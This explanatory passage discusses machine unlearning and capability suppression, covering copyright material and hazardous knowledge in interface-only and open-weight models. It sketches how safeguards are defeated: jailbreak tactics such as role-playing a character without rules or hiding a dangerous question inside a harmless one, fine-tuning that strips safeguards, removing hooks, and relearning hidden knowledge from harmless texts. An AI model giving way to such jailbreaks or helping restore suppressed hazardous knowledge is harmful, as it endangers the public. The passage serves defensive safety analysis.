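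Removing the protected works from the training data doesn't solve this either. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but some were personal photographs that showed him, and the model could still generate something very like him.

A company accused of copying might defend itself by retraining its model without the disputed work and showing that the new model still produces a similar image. Bogen and colleagues reject this defence because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. If the new model didn't produce a similar image, that would also be weak evidence, since two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs. A retrained model, or oracle, is therefore less useful in court than in a controlled experiment.

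For most copyright complaints, the view that behaviour can change without separating features is the better guide, because the harm is usually in the output. A developer should test the changed behaviour with rephrased requests and with related works, since these are the most likely ways for the material to reappear. Removal matters more when the complaint is that the data was used at all, as with the unauthorised mathematical reasoning.

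### Hazardous knowledge behind an interface

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argues that full removal of a capability is ideal, but that making it harder to restore would still reduce risk, particularly for models that users can reach only through an interface. DeepMind therefore uses the broader term "capability suppression".

The argument is strong here because users of an interface have few ways to attack the model. They can't change its weights, so they can't do the further training that undid RMU. They also can't remove a hook, so the main objection to many methods that clamp SAE features doesn't apply.

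Users can still try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. For example, a user might ask the model to play a character without rules or hide a dangerous question inside a harmless one. A model trained to refuse can still answer if a jailbreak works, whereas capability suppression is meant to make it unable to answer. If suppression forces an attacker to make more attempts, the company also has more chances to notice and end the conversation or switch the user to a weaker model.

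For this purpose, it can therefore be enough that the model doesn't output the knowledge, as long as determined prompting can't extract it. A low WMDP score on plainly worded questions doesn't show that such prompting would fail.

The knowledge could also return if the company lets customers fine-tune the model through the interface. DeepMind warns that even harmless-looking training data can remove safeguards. Because someone might also steal the weights, DeepMind recommends testing for dangerous capabilities without suppression, to estimate the worst case.

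A user may also supply the missing knowledge. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain the difficult parts. Another user might need only one detail about a chemical reaction, which looks harmless by itself. Preventing this could require deleting chemistry that schools teach. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) similarly concludes that unlearning is promising for removing data but can't fully control dangerous abilities that arise from combinations of harmless knowledge. Unlearning alone can't solve this problem, so the company also needs to monitor how people use the model.

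The view that behaviour can change without separating features is again the better guide. Separating them could still make the edit more precise, which would matter to the doctors and biologists who use the same model, but the company doesn't need full removal first.

### Hazardous knowledge in published weights

Publishing the weights removes most of these advantages. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model can't carry system-level safeguards by itself, so anyone who downloads it can run it without filters. They can also delete hooks and train the model for as long as they like without the developer seeing. One capable person could restore the knowledge and share the restored model with people who couldn't have restored it themselves. Recovery therefore has to be hard enough to deter the most skilled attackers, not just the typical user.

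The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals to limit what open-weight models know about harmful subjects so that they can resist harmful fine-tuning. Filtering the training data has this aim, as do training methods such as SGTM and GRAM, which keep knowledge of a subject in a removable part of the network. Stopping a model from outputting the knowledge is clearly not enough for this purpose, and the view that lasting removal requires a rebuilt or divided network gives the best guidance.

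Even removing knowledge gives little protection if a model can easily learn it through further training, as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models could with medical knowledge. A developer publishing a model's weights needs to know the total effort required to recover the knowledge, as well as how that compares with the effort an oracle would need to learn it.

Attackers can also choose the cheapest route. Suppose it costs $1,000 to restore the knowledge in a published model and $5,000 to teach it to a different open model. Raising the first figure to $5,000 makes an attack more expensive, but going further to $50,000 adds little, because the attacker would use the other model. Making knowledge more expensive to restore therefore still helps protect published weights, but only up to the price of the attacker's next best alternative.

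An attacker also has to find the right training texts. One who has documents with the dangerous details already possesses much of what the developer wanted to withhold, although a model might still help to explain or apply them. Relearning is more worrying if harmless texts on the same subject bring the details back, as texts without the answers partly did after unlearning with PISCES. Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore test whether retraining the model on harmless material from the same field restores facts that the material leaves out.
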